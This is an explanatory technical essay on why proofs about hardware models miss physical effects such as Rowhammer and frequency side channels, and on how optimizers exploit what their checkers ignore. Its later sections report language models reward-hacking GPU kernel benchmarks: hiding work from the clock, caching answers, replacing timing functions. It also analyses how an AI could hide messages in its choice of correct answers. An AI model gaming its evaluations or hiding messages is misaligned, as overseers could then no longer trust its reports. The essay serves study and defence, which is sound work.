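Intel has stated that all its processors are affected. The researchers confirmed the effect on Intel Core processors from the 8th to the 11th generation and on AMD processors with the Zen 2 and Zen 3 designs, according to their page, *Hertzbleed Attack*. They had not confirmed whether processors from other companies, such as Arm, were affected. Turning off Turbo Boost, which raises the frequency when there is power to spare, does not fully solve the problem. In BleepingComputer's *New Hertzbleed side channel attack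 affects Intel AMD CPUs*, Intel attributes the channel to throttling at a power or current limit, which happens with or without Turbo Boost.

Hertzbleed doesn't invalidate proofs about clock cycles, but it makes them less useful. In Reineke's definition, the attacker receives one observation per clock cycle, and the model doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts. A processor can therefore satisfy such a leakage contract and still leak through its frequency. Researchers could let the attacker measure real time, but a sound contract would then have to expose any value that noticeably affects power. Hardly any ordinary cryptographic code would be secure under that contract, and the prefetcher in Apple's processors raises a similar problem.

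Time protection has a similar gap. Its proof lets durations depend on hidden state as long as the kernel partitions or resets that state. Clock frequency depends on how much power the chip has drawn recently, possibly while another domain was running, and clearing a core's caches and predictors doesn't remove this effect. An operating system would probably have to fix the frequency at a level that never triggers throttling, which would reduce performance.

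### Memory that changes without a write

Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it regularly. The cells are arranged in rows, and the memory has to activate a row before reading from it. *ρHammer* (2025) explains that each activation draws a tiny amount of charge from nearby rows. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, bits in a neighboring row can flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The program can use ordinary reads if it keeps removing the data from the cache, so that each read reaches the DRAM.

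Yoongu Kim and colleagues published the first systematic measurements of Rowhammer errors in 2014, in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. They caused errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers. In the most vulnerable modules, about 139,000 activations of a memory row were enough to cause an error.

*Thunderhammer* (2025) attributes the problem to smaller cells packed more closely together. On DDR3 memory, attackers needed to activate only one or two rows next to the victim. Manufacturers then added Target Row Refresh, which tracks frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbors early. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes how attackers evaded this defense on DDR4 modules by hammering so many rows that the tracker could not count them all. Other attackers timed their accesses to match when the defense acts.

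DDR5, the current generation for PCs and servers, at first seemed much safer. *TFL* (2026), a paper on flipping bits in language models, summarizes the results. ZenHammer, the first successful attack on DDR5, worked on only one of ten modules. Later analyses found that more frequent refreshes and undocumented defenses made it hard to activate a row often enough to flip bits, but the cells themselves were no sturdier. The Phoenix attack has since overcome these obstacles and flips bits reliably on modern DDR5 systems.

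*GPUHammer* showed that graphics memory is also vulnerable. *HammerSim* (2026), which presents a tool for modeling the effect, cites GDDRHammer, a 2026 attack that starts on a graphics processor and reaches other components. Attackers can also use devices that access memory directly. *Thunderhammer* mentions an attack through network cards that bypasses the hardware meant to confine such devices to their own memory. The newest countermeasures include a counter for each memory row, so no tracker can overflow.

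Rowhammer can make a machine violate its functional specification, whereas a timing channel leaves everything the ISA states about registers and memory true. Under the ISA, reading one address never changes the data at another, but on a vulnerable machine it can.

In this case the specification leaves out charges and the distances between rows, which can alter the values it does contain. Proofs of integrity therefore also fail to protect the real machine. seL4's integrity theorem rules out changes to data without permission, but a program on vulnerable hardware could flip a bit in another program's page, or in the tables that determine which pages it may use. Cache coloring would not prevent this, because a page's color determines its place in the cache, not which rows lie next to it in memory.

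A loss of integrity can also expose secrets. *DejaVu* (2026), a paper on DRAM, cites work that recovered web servers' signing keys from signatures computed with flipped bits.

### What a proof about a model can establish

The idea that a proof cannot guarantee how a physical machine behaves is much older than Rowhammer. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that programs rest on models, which are always partial, while computers act in the world. A proof of correctness does not establish that the program or its specification matches the world. One of his examples was an early-warning station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. If a specification omits the moon, proving that a program satisfies it will not reveal the mistake.

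The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished between an abstract machine, whose behavior follows from axioms, and a physical computer, whose behavior depends on physical causes. One can prove what a program does on the abstract machine. Whether a physical computer behaves as the axioms describe is an empirical question, and evidence can support an answer but never make it certain.

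Murray and van Oorschot apply this distinction to security. They write that a Rowhammer attack on a verified system refutes the implicit assumption that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The attack does not refute the theorem, which is only about the model. They also quote a US National Science Foundation workshop report, according to which formal methods can prove a system secure against all possible attacks "up to modeling assumptions", meaning only the attacks that the model can represent.

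A usable model has to omit some physical quantities, and any of them might affect or reveal something that matters. A theorem about the model therefore can't by itself show that the device is secure.

But the argument doesn't show that any particular omission matters, and it also applies to every other method. Testing a program, for example, provides assurance only if the program behaves in use as it did in the tests. Civil engineers calculate whether a bridge will hold, but Murray and van Oorschot observe that nobody calls the bridge "formally verified". The argument is a good reason to avoid the word "guarantee", but it doesn't justify avoiding proofs.

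A model can also be inaccurate and still good enough for the property in question. Arm's manual leaves some results "UNKNOWN", meaning that they may vary from moment to moment. Researchers have proved isolation between programs using a formal model that treats every such result as one fixed, unspecified value. One could almost certainly prove in this model that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which may be false on a real chip. Murray and van Oorschot still consider the isolation proofs reasonable, because the manual also forbids unknown values from revealing protected data.

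### Listing, testing and reducing the assumptions

Defenders of formal methods reply that proofs make the remaining uncertainty easier to deal with. In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, Chlipala (2018) hopes that proofs could end the cycle in which every new attack needs its own remedy. Metzger (2017) claims more modestly, in *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, that we probably can't know everything security requires, but we know many forms of insecurity from experience and can show that they are absent.

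Reviewers can also test some of the assumptions behind a proof. Arm's *How can you trust formally verified software?* (2017) recommends using a specification for several purposes, such as checking processor designs as well as programs, because an error that one group misses may cause trouble for another. Other researchers ran many tests on real Arm processors to validate the instruction set model behind the isolation proofs.

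*Complete Leakage Modelling for Responsibly Engineered Simulators* reports an estimate that ELMO, an earlier model of a processor's power consumption, captures over 80% of the variation that depends on data. Researchers can test whether such a model is missing relevant state without knowing what that state is. The statistical test that Gao and Oswald (2022) proposed in *A Novel Completeness Test and its Application* compares the model with a larger one that contains it. If the larger model explains the measurements significantly better, the smaller one is missing something. The test can detect missing state only if the larger model includes it in some form, and the result applies only to the quantity that the researchers measured.

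seL4 provides an example of a gap that researchers found and then used to improve their model. Within a month of Murray and colleagues' warning about registers that the kernel never reads, Anna Lyons discovered such a case on the very Arm platform they had verified. Certain instructions that coordinate access to shared memory set a hidden marker, and the kernel did not clear it when switching between programs. Two programs that were supposed to be isolated could therefore have used it to communicate. The researchers then searched for similar state by proving a confidentiality property about a more detailed model of the instruction set.

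Changes made for a proof can also open channels outside its model. Murray and van Oorschot mention that the scheduler added to seL4 for the confidentiality proof might introduce certain timing channels. They also expect a proof to keep some of its value if one assumption on a long list is false, but they know of no way to measure how much.

### Known and unknown omissions

A known omission allows specific precautions. Engineers can measure the channel, limit its rate, or keep the system out of places where it matters. For an unknown omission, they can only take general ones. The cases so far don't divide neatly into the two kinds:

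| What was missing | What researchers knew at the time |
|---|---|
| Time, in seL4's 2013 confidentiality proof | They knew that timing channels existed and excluded them |
| Glitches, in the 2022 power contracts | Researchers had described these leaks by 2005 |
| The marker on Arm, in seL4's confidentiality proof | They had warned of such gaps but missed this one |
| Frequency that depends on data, in the rules for constant-time code | Frequency scaling was familiar, but its use for remote attacks on such code was not |
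| Disturbance between memory rows, in seL4's 2009 correctness proof | The first systematic measurements appeared five years later |

In most of these cases, engineers already knew about the component or the effect, but they had not decided to model it or did not know that it was connected to a secret. The sample is small and includes only omissions that people eventually noticed, so it can't show how many remain. It does suggest that a list of components would not be enough. Engineers would also have to examine how the components affect each other, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of components.

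Removing whole classes of sharing, as Microreset does inside a core, avoids some of this work. Running two programs on separate computers goes further, because they then share no caches, memory rows or power limit, whether or not anyone has thought of a way to exploit them. The computers are still connected by whatever passes between them, including the timing of their messages, and may still affect each other through heat or radiation. Separate computers are expensive, but they leave a designer far fewer connections to consider.

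### Can a rule cover what nobody has named?

No device that stores a secret can keep everything except its permitted outputs from varying with that secret. A memory cell that holds 1 is in a different physical state from one that holds 0, and anyone who could measure the cell's charge would see the difference. A general rule that nothing but the permitted outputs may vary with the secret therefore can't replace the list of channels if the rule is taken literally.

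The rule therefore needs a boundary between the device and the observer. It could require that nothing outside a sealed box vary with the secret, except for the messages on one cable. This version specifies a place instead of a list of quantities, and even someone who has never heard of caches or clock frequencies can understand it.

Information theory helps to make this precise. Let B be a record of everything that crosses the boundary, and let O be anything an observer computes from B, possibly with the help of random numbers unrelated to the secret. Write I(secret; B) for the amount of information that B provides about the secret, which is zero if the two are statistically independent. Then

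```
I(secret; O)  ≤  I(secret; B)
```

This is the data-processing inequality, which Haring and colleagues use to transfer security from a contract to the hardware. If B contains no information about the secret, neither does anything computed from it. A proof about B therefore covers every observation computed from B, including those nobody has named.

B is hard to choose. Suppose it records the cycles in which instructions retire. Constant-time code can make this record independent of the secret, but the record doesn't determine the duration in seconds, so the proof doesn't cover Hertzbleed. Suppose instead that B records the switching of every gate in the chip. The frequency then follows from B and conditions unrelated to the secret, such as room temperature, so a proof that B is independent of the secret would cover Hertzbleed without mentioning frequency. But a chip that computes with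 a secret has to switch some gates differently for different secrets, so this B can't be independent of the secret. Power contracts avoid this problem by limiting how many signals the attacker can combine, which is again an assumption about the observer.

The rule is thus easier to satisfy when the observer is a program that never handles the secret, such as another tenant on a cloud server, than when the observer can measure the chip that handles it. For the tenant, B only has to include what reaches the tenant's own part of the machine. Someone still has to determine what reaches it, and a proof can do so only for the quantities in its model.

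An engineer can instead look for leaks by measurement, choosing secrets at random, recording whatever the available instruments can detect outside the boundary, and checking for any dependence on the secret. This requires no theory of how the leak works, as Cock and colleagues' unexplained leak on seL4 illustrates. But each instrument measures particular quantities with limited precision, so the engineer still has to decide which observables to cover when choosing instruments. A negative result covers only what those instruments could have detected in the time available.

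A similar rule for integrity, that only permitted writes may change data, is easier to check. A leak usually leaves no trace, as Lampson noted, but a flipped bit changes a value that the specification describes. A program can store a checksum with its data and check later that they still match. A mismatch reveals a change, whether the cause was Rowhammer, a cosmic ray or an undiscovered fault. How well this works depends on the checksum. Common error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit in a word and detects two, but can miss three or more. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip may also be able to change the checksum to match, unless it depends on a secret key.

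## What optimizers do with effects their checker does not measure

People who exploit a hidden effect usually know or suspect that it exists, but an automated solver can come to depend on an effect that nobody involved has thought of. A solver here is any procedure that proposes solutions and keeps those that pass a check and score well. It may make random changes to a program or circuit, or it may be a language model whose developers train it, or select its answers, based on how fast its code runs.

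### What the score rewards and what drifts

A candidate solution has modeled behavior, which the specification mentions and the checker tests, and unmodeled behavior, which is everything else it does on a real machine. For a candidate x, write m(x) for the modeled part and u(x) for the unmodeled part. The solver looks for

```
the x with the highest score  S(m(x), u(x))
among all x for which m(x) passes the check
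```

Engineers often use such a search to make a program faster without changing its results. All candidates that pass the check then have the same m(x), so their scores differ only because of u(x), the behavior that the specification leaves out.

An unmodeled quantity that doesn't affect the score drifts during optimization, because nothing pushes it in a particular direction or holds it in place. Its final value depends on its starting value, chance, and whether it tends to change along with something the score rewards.

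Optimizers can change a program's memory use even when their score ignores it. In *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), seven language models wrote GPU kernels, which are programs for graphics processors, to speed up 250 standard machine-learning computations. The usual score ignores memory, so it does not directly reward using more or less of it. Of the correct kernels by the best model, GPT-5.5, 28% needed more memory at their peak than the standard implementation. On the simplest problems, 82% of its solutions needed less, because merging operations avoids storing intermediate results, but on whole neural networks only 36% did.

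### A faster way to reject a wrong tag

Optimizing for speed can also open a side channel while the program still passes every functional check. Suppose a server accepts a message only if it carries the right authentication tag, a 16-byte value that depends on the message and a secret key. The server computes the right tag and compares it with the one it received. An optimizer has to minimize the average time to reject a wrong tag, which is proportional to the number of bytes the server compares.

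The original program compares all 16 bytes and then decides. A faster one stops at the first byte that differs. If the bytes of wrong tags are random, it needs a second comparison in one case out of 256, a third in one out of 65,536, and so on. The expected number of comparisons is

```
1 + 1/256 + 1/256² + … + 1/256¹⁵  ≈  1.004
```

Both programs accept the right tag and reject all others, so a functional correctness checker has to pass both. The second scores almost 16 times better.

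Suppose an attacker who doesn't have the key wants the server to accept a forged message, and can tell from the response time how many bytes the server compared. A longer time means one more byte is right, so the attacker can find the 16 bytes one after another. Each has 256 possible values, so this takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while blind guessing could take 2¹²⁸. Real measurements are noisy, but even repeating every guess a million times would take only about 4 billion messages.

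The result depends on what the score measures. If the optimizer minimized the longest possible time instead of the average, the two programs would tie, because a tag that differs only in its last byte takes 16 comparisons in both. A search that keeps changes with equal scores could then end with either program.

How much a tag check leaks also depends on the instructions available. A processor that compares 8 bytes at once needs about one comparison to reject a random tag, and the attacker needs up to 2 × 2⁶⁴ guesses. If a single instruction compares all 16 bytes, the attacker learns nothing from the number of comparisons. Both versions are at least as fast as comparing byte by byte, so optimizing for speed without considering the leak does not always make it worse.

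### Circuits that evolved on real hardware

The optimizer in the tag example exploits a quantity that everyone knows about, but in experiments with evolving circuits, the experimenters could not fully explain what the solutions relied on.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, described a search that configured an FPGA, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output high for one and low for the other. It could use 100 cells in a corner of the chip, but no clock or external components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, and the input periods were about five orders of magnitude longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

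A string of 1,800 bits determined how the cells were connected and what each one computed. The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation it loaded every string into the chip, measured the circuit's output, and produced new strings by combining and slightly changing the better ones. For each test, the circuit received ten half-second tones in random order while a separate device added up its output voltage:

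```
fitness  =  1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of readings at 1 kHz)
                     −  k₂ × (sum of readings at 10 kHz) |
```

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the search failed when they were equal. The measuring device responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a useless circuit that copied its input to its output earned a small positive score, and the search got stuck on such circuits.

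With the correction, the search ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Along the way, the output showed waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The transistors in a logic gate normally switch fully on or off as long as the designer follows certain rules, but the score did not require circuits to follow them.

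Thompson then looked for which cells the circuit needed. He traced the wires and found that only about half of the cells had any path to the output. He also held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. The circuit needed 32 cells, including some with no logical connection to the output. Fixing the value of one of these severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

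The same circuit also shows drift, since the other 68 cells could have had different settings without measurably affecting the output. Chance may not fully explain their number, however, because Thompson noted that searches of this kind tend to favor circuits that few random changes can damage.

The circuit worked over the range of about 10 °C it was exposed to during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady for one of the two tones. When he loaded the circuit into a different area of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only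 circuits that worked on all of them would score well.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described a search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly alternating signal. Layzell's equipment connected ten transistors through programmable switches. Oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started:

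```
fitness  =  a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)   if f > 60 Hz
fitness  =  a                                                       otherwise
```

Here, *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, f_target is the desired 25 kHz, and k is a constant. f_min and f_max, the lowest and highest of 20 readings, measure how steady the frequency is. The 60 Hz limit prevented a circuit from earning the frequency reward by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

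Ten of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The experimenters had guarded against mains hum but not radio, and the scoring formula did not include the signal's source.

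Other circuits relied on their surroundings. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because it gave them a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected did not oscillate.

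Bird and Layzell concluded that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the interactions its programmers put in. A search can select for an unmodeled physical effect only if it influences the score, which usually requires testing candidates on real hardware.

### A search that stayed constant-time

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023), another search on real hardware, avoided the kind of leak in the tag example. It optimizes arithmetic for cryptography, starting with a correct program in assembly language. It moves an operation or replaces an instruction with an equivalent one, times both versions on the target processor, and keeps the new version unless it is slower. It needs no model of the processor's caches or pipeline.

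Timing noise could mislead the search, so CryptOpt runs the two versions repeatedly in random order and compares their median times. After 200,000 changes per run, its code was on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's across ten Intel and AMD processors.

A separate checker then compares the finished code with the program it should implement. Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker correct in the proof assistant Coq, so a mistake in the search cannot lead to wrong results. The theorem guarantees that the code computes the right outputs, restores certain registers and leaves all other memory untouched. It does not cover time, branches or the order of memory accesses, so code with the early exit from the tag example would satisfy a theorem like this.

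CryptOpt's output stayed constant-time because its search could reach only constant-time programs. The programs it starts from contain no branches and no memory accesses that depend on secrets, and every permitted change either preserves the sequence of branches and addresses or adds accesses at fixed positions.

The checker is a second safeguard against timing leaks, although its theorem doesn't cover them. It rejects all jumps and accepts only addresses at fixed offsets from the function's arguments or the stack pointer. It apparently doesn't support division, but it does support multiplication, so the code can still leak on processors where multiplication time depends on the operands.

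Restricting the search helped with scale as well as security. CryptOpt considers only programs that compute the right function, which allowed it to optimize functions with more than a thousand instructions. Searches that freely change, delete and insert instructions have mostly handled programs of a few dozen instructions. They might find faster programs that CryptOpt cannot, but some of these would probably leak.

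The restrictions do not cover everything an attacker could measure. CryptOpt keeps changes that leave the speed the same, and neither its score nor its checker accounts for power consumption. Chance therefore partly determines which values follow each other in a register, and on some devices this could reveal secrets to an attacker who measures power.

### AI-written kernels and the clock

Developers now use language models to write and optimize GPU kernels, and they evaluate the kernels with an automatic test program called a harness. The harness runs a kernel on some inputs, compares the outputs with those of a reference program, and measures the time. Several groups have found cases of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a kernel scores well because of a flaw in the harness.

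*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports one of the highest measured rates of optimizers exploiting a gap in their checker. Its developers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for writing correct and fast GPU programs, called kernels. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams, at the same time, but the harness timed only the main stream. Of the 250 kernels, 82 (32.8%) moved work to another stream, so the clock could stop before that work ended. This produced an apparent overall speedup of 18×.

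Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, counted more kinds of exploits. They ran a system of AI agents on 235 kernel problems at NVIDIA and flagged 14.5% of its submissions:

| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computed with lower precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced functions that the harness used to measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
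| Moved work to a stream that the clock did not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored a correct result and returned it during the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |
| All exploits, including rarer ones | 589 | 14.5% |

The most common exploit, computing with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, is also the most debatable. It really does make a kernel faster, and Lin and colleagues allow it on problems that don't need full precision if the result stays within a tight tolerance. Without this category, the rate would be about 8%. The total includes only exploits detected by automatic tests and a language model judge, so the true rate could be higher, and some flags could be mistakes.

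A kernel can benefit from a flaw in its evaluation without containing a deliberate trick. In one case, a program recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay them quickly, but the recording missed the actual computation, which ran on a different stream. The first pass produced the right output, and the timed replays did nothing. Lin and colleagues describe this as a sophisticated exploit, but an ordinary programming mistake could have the same effect. A search that keeps the fastest passing program would favor it either way.

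The largest apparent speedups have come from programs that return stored answers. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speedups above 1,000× in early runs, in which a kernel could return an earlier output and still pass the correctness check. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) deliberately weakened its own protections to see what agents would do. With fixed inputs, one program by the model Qwen3.8-27B reached 5,309× by storing its result and recognizing the input from its memory address and a few of its values. On new inputs, the program was still 20× faster than the baseline, so most of the score was false but part of the improvement was real.

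Other kernels exploited gaps in the test inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel by GPT-5.5 for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The harness used only numbers between 0 and 1. If an input had the same size as the test input, the kernel returned it unchanged, which was correct for every number in the test and gave a speedup of 374×. When Zhang and colleagues added negative, very small and larger inputs, such shortcuts failed.

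The models' scores had been too high mainly because their kernels were compared with an unnecessarily slow standard implementation, not because of exploits. Under the stricter evaluation, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower on average than the standard implementation. Most of the drop came from turning on a hardware feature for the standard implementation, which anyone can do with one line of code. On the problems that combine several operations, this change alone reduced the speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the stricter inputs then reduced it only to 0.85×. The inputs mattered more on the simplest problems, where they lowered the speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×.

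Exploits can also satisfy a requirement without making anything faster. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) found training outputs that called the standard implementation and then passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it. *Kevin* (2025) explains that if a model is too weak to write a correct kernel, copied reference code may be the only output that earns a reward, so training makes it more common. Using a stronger model reduced the problem, but that model still rewrote easy operations and left the computationally heavy ones to the standard implementation.

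### Repairing the harness

Once developers know about an exploit, they can usually block it. They can make the clock wait for all streams, use new inputs in every run, and check that nobody has replaced the timing functions. Lin and colleagues also shift the memory addresses before each run so that a kernel can't use an address to identify an earlier input.

These repairs can exclude legitimate code. Lin and colleagues forbid multiple streams, although they can make some programs faster. Zhang and colleagues vary input values but not input sizes, because engineers often write kernels for one size. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) proposes distinguishing specialization from exploitation by replacing the test data with equivalent data, since a real optimization should keep most of its benefit.

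*SpecBench* (2026) quantifies a similar comparison. It counts an optimization as reward hacking if it improves a public score but not a private one, measured on a more complex use of the same code. On its 43 kernel problems, this means the public speedup is above 1× and the optimization either has a private speedup of at most 1× or fails the private test. This definition doesn't require a list of tricks, but it also counts honest optimizations that happen not to help in the larger program.

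Another approach is to check whether a result is physically plausible. Lin and colleagues calculate a lower limit for the running time from the amount of computation and data a problem requires and the speed of the hardware:

```
minimum time  =  the larger of   operations / computing speed
                         and     bytes moved / memory speed
```

A kernel that appears to beat this limit needs a closer look, even if nobody knows how it did so. The test misses exploits that stay above the limit. It can also raise false alarms, because the calculation uses only the sizes of the inputs, and their values may allow a valid shortcut.

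*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) scores each kernel inside a complete AI system by measuring how long a user waits for the first piece of the answer and for each later one. The clock runs in a separate process that the kernel cannot reach. Hiding work on another stream should not improve the score, because the user still has to wait for that work. This score is closer to what the developers want, but it still leaves out anything that affects neither waiting time nor accuracy.

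### False gains and physical effects

Harness flaws and physical side effects both let a candidate score well for reasons its designers did not intend. They differ in whether the gain is real and in how one can remove it:

| Case | Is the gain real? | What removes or exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Work hidden from the clock | No | A clock that waits for all the work |
| Stored answers | Only if the same inputs return | New inputs in every run |
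| ReLU that returns its input | Only without negative numbers | Negative test inputs |
| Amplified radio signals | There is a signal, but the circuit does not generate it | Tests away from the computers |
| Coupling between cells in Thompson's circuit | Yes, under conditions like those of the search | Tests on other chips and at other temperatures |
| Early exit when comparing tags | Yes, everywhere | A requirement that timing not depend on the tag |

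Repairing a clock eliminates a false speedup, but it would not have changed Thompson's result, because his circuit did the task it was scored on, using effects that the usual model of a digital chip leaves out. The early exit differs from both because it is faster on any machine but worsens a quantity that nobody scored.

*HPCAgent-Bench* describes a case that falls between a harness flaw and a physical effect. Two programs in a CPU test ran code on a GPU that the test's designers had left accessible. The CPU and GPU are on the same chip and share memory, so the programs did not have to copy the data. The speedup was real, but it came from hardware that the test was not supposed to include.

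All the kernel exploits described in these papers work through software or through hardware that programs can use openly. None depends on heat, radio signals or unintended coupling between circuits. Lin and colleagues guard against some physical influences by fixing the GPU's clock frequency at 1,500 MHz and clearing one of its caches before each timed run. They report no submission that tried to exploit either effect. The lack of reported attempts is weak evidence that such exploits are rare, because the harness removed the advantage they would give and its checks mainly targeted software tricks.

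The kernel studies also provide little evidence about timing leaks. Lin and colleagues score kernels on correctness and speed, and Zhang and colleagues score them on memory use as well. A kernel whose running time depended on private data could do well on all of these measures, and neither group tested for that dependence.

### Making the leak the score

In all these searches, any leak or dependence on the environment was a by-product. Security researchers can instead use the leak as the score, so that the search targets unmodeled behavior directly. Osiris, a tool that Daniel Weber and colleagues presented in 2021, automatically generates and tests short sequences of instructions. It found four timing channels on Intel and AMD processors that nobody had described before. Revizor found previously unknown leaks by testing processors against leakage contracts.

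AutoCAT, which Mulong Luo and colleagues presented in 2023, uses reinforcement learning to search for ways to extract a secret through a cache. It needs no description of the cache's internal design. It rediscovered known kinds of attack and found a new one that leaked information without triggering a detector based on the processor's event counters. The detector could recognize an attack only through the events it counted.

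## How far a more capable solver could exploit unmodeled effects

A search can find a side channel without using knowledge of how the processor works, as Osiris did, and *BETA* (2024) also treats processors as black boxes when it looks for timing attacks. A solver therefore doesn't have to be generally intelligent to exploit an effect that its specification leaves out, but a more capable solver could exploit effects that a blind search would almost never find.

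### What exploitation requires

A solver can systematically exploit an unmodeled effect only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Its candidates can influence the effect.
2. Something rewards the effect, either the current score or a tendency left over from earlier training.
3. The solver gets feedback from the real device, or already knows enough about such devices to predict the effect.

Thompson's evolved circuit met the last condition through feedback alone. The search had no model of electronics, but it tested candidate circuits on the chip about 250,000 times. CryptOpt, by contrast, could not introduce secret-dependent branches, because none of its permitted changes creates a branch.

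A search may fail even when all the conditions hold. Suppose an exploit requires 40 correct yes-or-no choices. If each correct choice improves the score a little, a search can settle them one by one in about 40 tests, but if only the complete combination has any effect, a blind search needs about 550 billion tests on average. Layzell addressed this problem by adding an extra reward for any strong output. A solver that knows how the mechanism works can construct the whole combination without searching.

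Greater capability matters most for exploits that don't work until every part is in place. Spectre is probably one of these, since an attacker gains nothing from making the processor mispredict a branch unless there is also code that leaves the secret in the cache.

### Solvers that model only mathematics

One way to limit what a solver knows is to restrict its subject matter. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that safety researchers should put more effort into AI systems that do not model people, mainly because modeling people makes audits less reliable. For example, if an AI system designs a city's transit network, people's approval of the design is weaker evidence that it is good when the system has learned what people approve of.

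For example, suppose half of a system's designs are good and the judges approve every good one. If they also approve 1% of the bad designs, an approved design has a 99% chance of being good. If the system has learned to make bad designs look good, so that the judges approve 90% of them, that chance falls to 53%.

Kumar and Garrabrant add that a bug would be more dangerous in a system that could use its knowledge of people to manipulate them. They give theorem proving as an example of a task that does not depend on people, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to get from such tasks to a better future.

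The argument is about people, and it does not extend to hardware when a solver's score comes from a physical machine. Such a solver can exploit physical effects even if it knows only mathematics. Suppose a solver searches for proofs, and its score depends on how many seconds a computer takes to check each one. Two proofs of the same length can take different times because of how their data fit into the cache. The search will favor the faster proof even though the solver has no concept of a cache.

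If the score is instead the number of steps in the proof, it depends only on the modeled part of a candidate, m(x), which here is the text of the proof:

```
if    m(x) = m(y)
then  score(x) = score(y)
```

Candidates with the same text then get the same score, whatever their physical effects on the machine. Selecting by score favors a physical effect only when it correlates with the number of steps. For example, shorter proofs may take less energy to check.

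This can fail in practice because a physical computer has to calculate the score. If the checker gives up after ten seconds, time affects the result again. A memory error that turned a rejection into an acceptance would also help a candidate, and a search could learn to cause such errors if they occurred often enough. This seems unlikely for ordinary proofs, and rechecking accepted proofs would expose most of these errors.

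Whether a blind search can exploit physical effects depends more on where its score comes from than on the subject of its task. A solver that works on theorems but is scored on measured speed can exploit them, while one that designs circuits entirely in a simulator can exploit only the simulator's errors.

### Solvers that already know about hardware

A language model's training text may include descriptions of Spectre, Rowhammer and the layout of common caches. The model can therefore learn that such effects exist without feedback from a device. Restricting its current task to mathematics does not remove this information.

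Developers could try to keep a solver from learning about people and hardware in the first place. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world would be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. They also point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. Training data probably contains information about hardware too. For example, the way optimized programs arrange their data may reveal the usual size of a cache line.

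Even if a solver knows how to exploit unmodeled effects, a score computed inside the formal model gives it no new reason to do so. But the solver may have learned to exploit hardware in earlier training, for instance when its developers rewarded it for fast GPU code. Whether that habit would carry over to a proof task is an empirical question that can't be settled from the definition of the new score. Developers who don't want to rely on the answer have to limit what the solver can influence.

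### How many bits an answer can carry

One way to limit the solver's influence is to restrict its choice of answers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) considers an AI system that might hide messages in correct solutions. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is correct and unique. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, she suggests limiting how much information the choice of solution can contain.

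A number has only one list of prime factors in ascending order, but many different programs can usually pass the same functional check. If a program has 100 places where either of two equivalent instructions would do, the solver can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ versions and convey 100 bits by its choice.

A reader who commented on Ammann's post noted that response time and energy use could carry further information. If an observer can distinguish N outcomes, one query conveys at most log₂ N bits. An accept-or-reject answer has two outcomes. Ten distinguishable response times multiply this to 20, which adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits:

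| What the solver can vary | Most bits per query | Most bits in 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1 | 1,000 (125 bytes) |
| Accept or reject, with ten response times | 4.32 | 4,322 (540 bytes) |
| The same, with 100 free choices in each accepted answer | 103.32 | 103,322 (12.9 kilobytes) |

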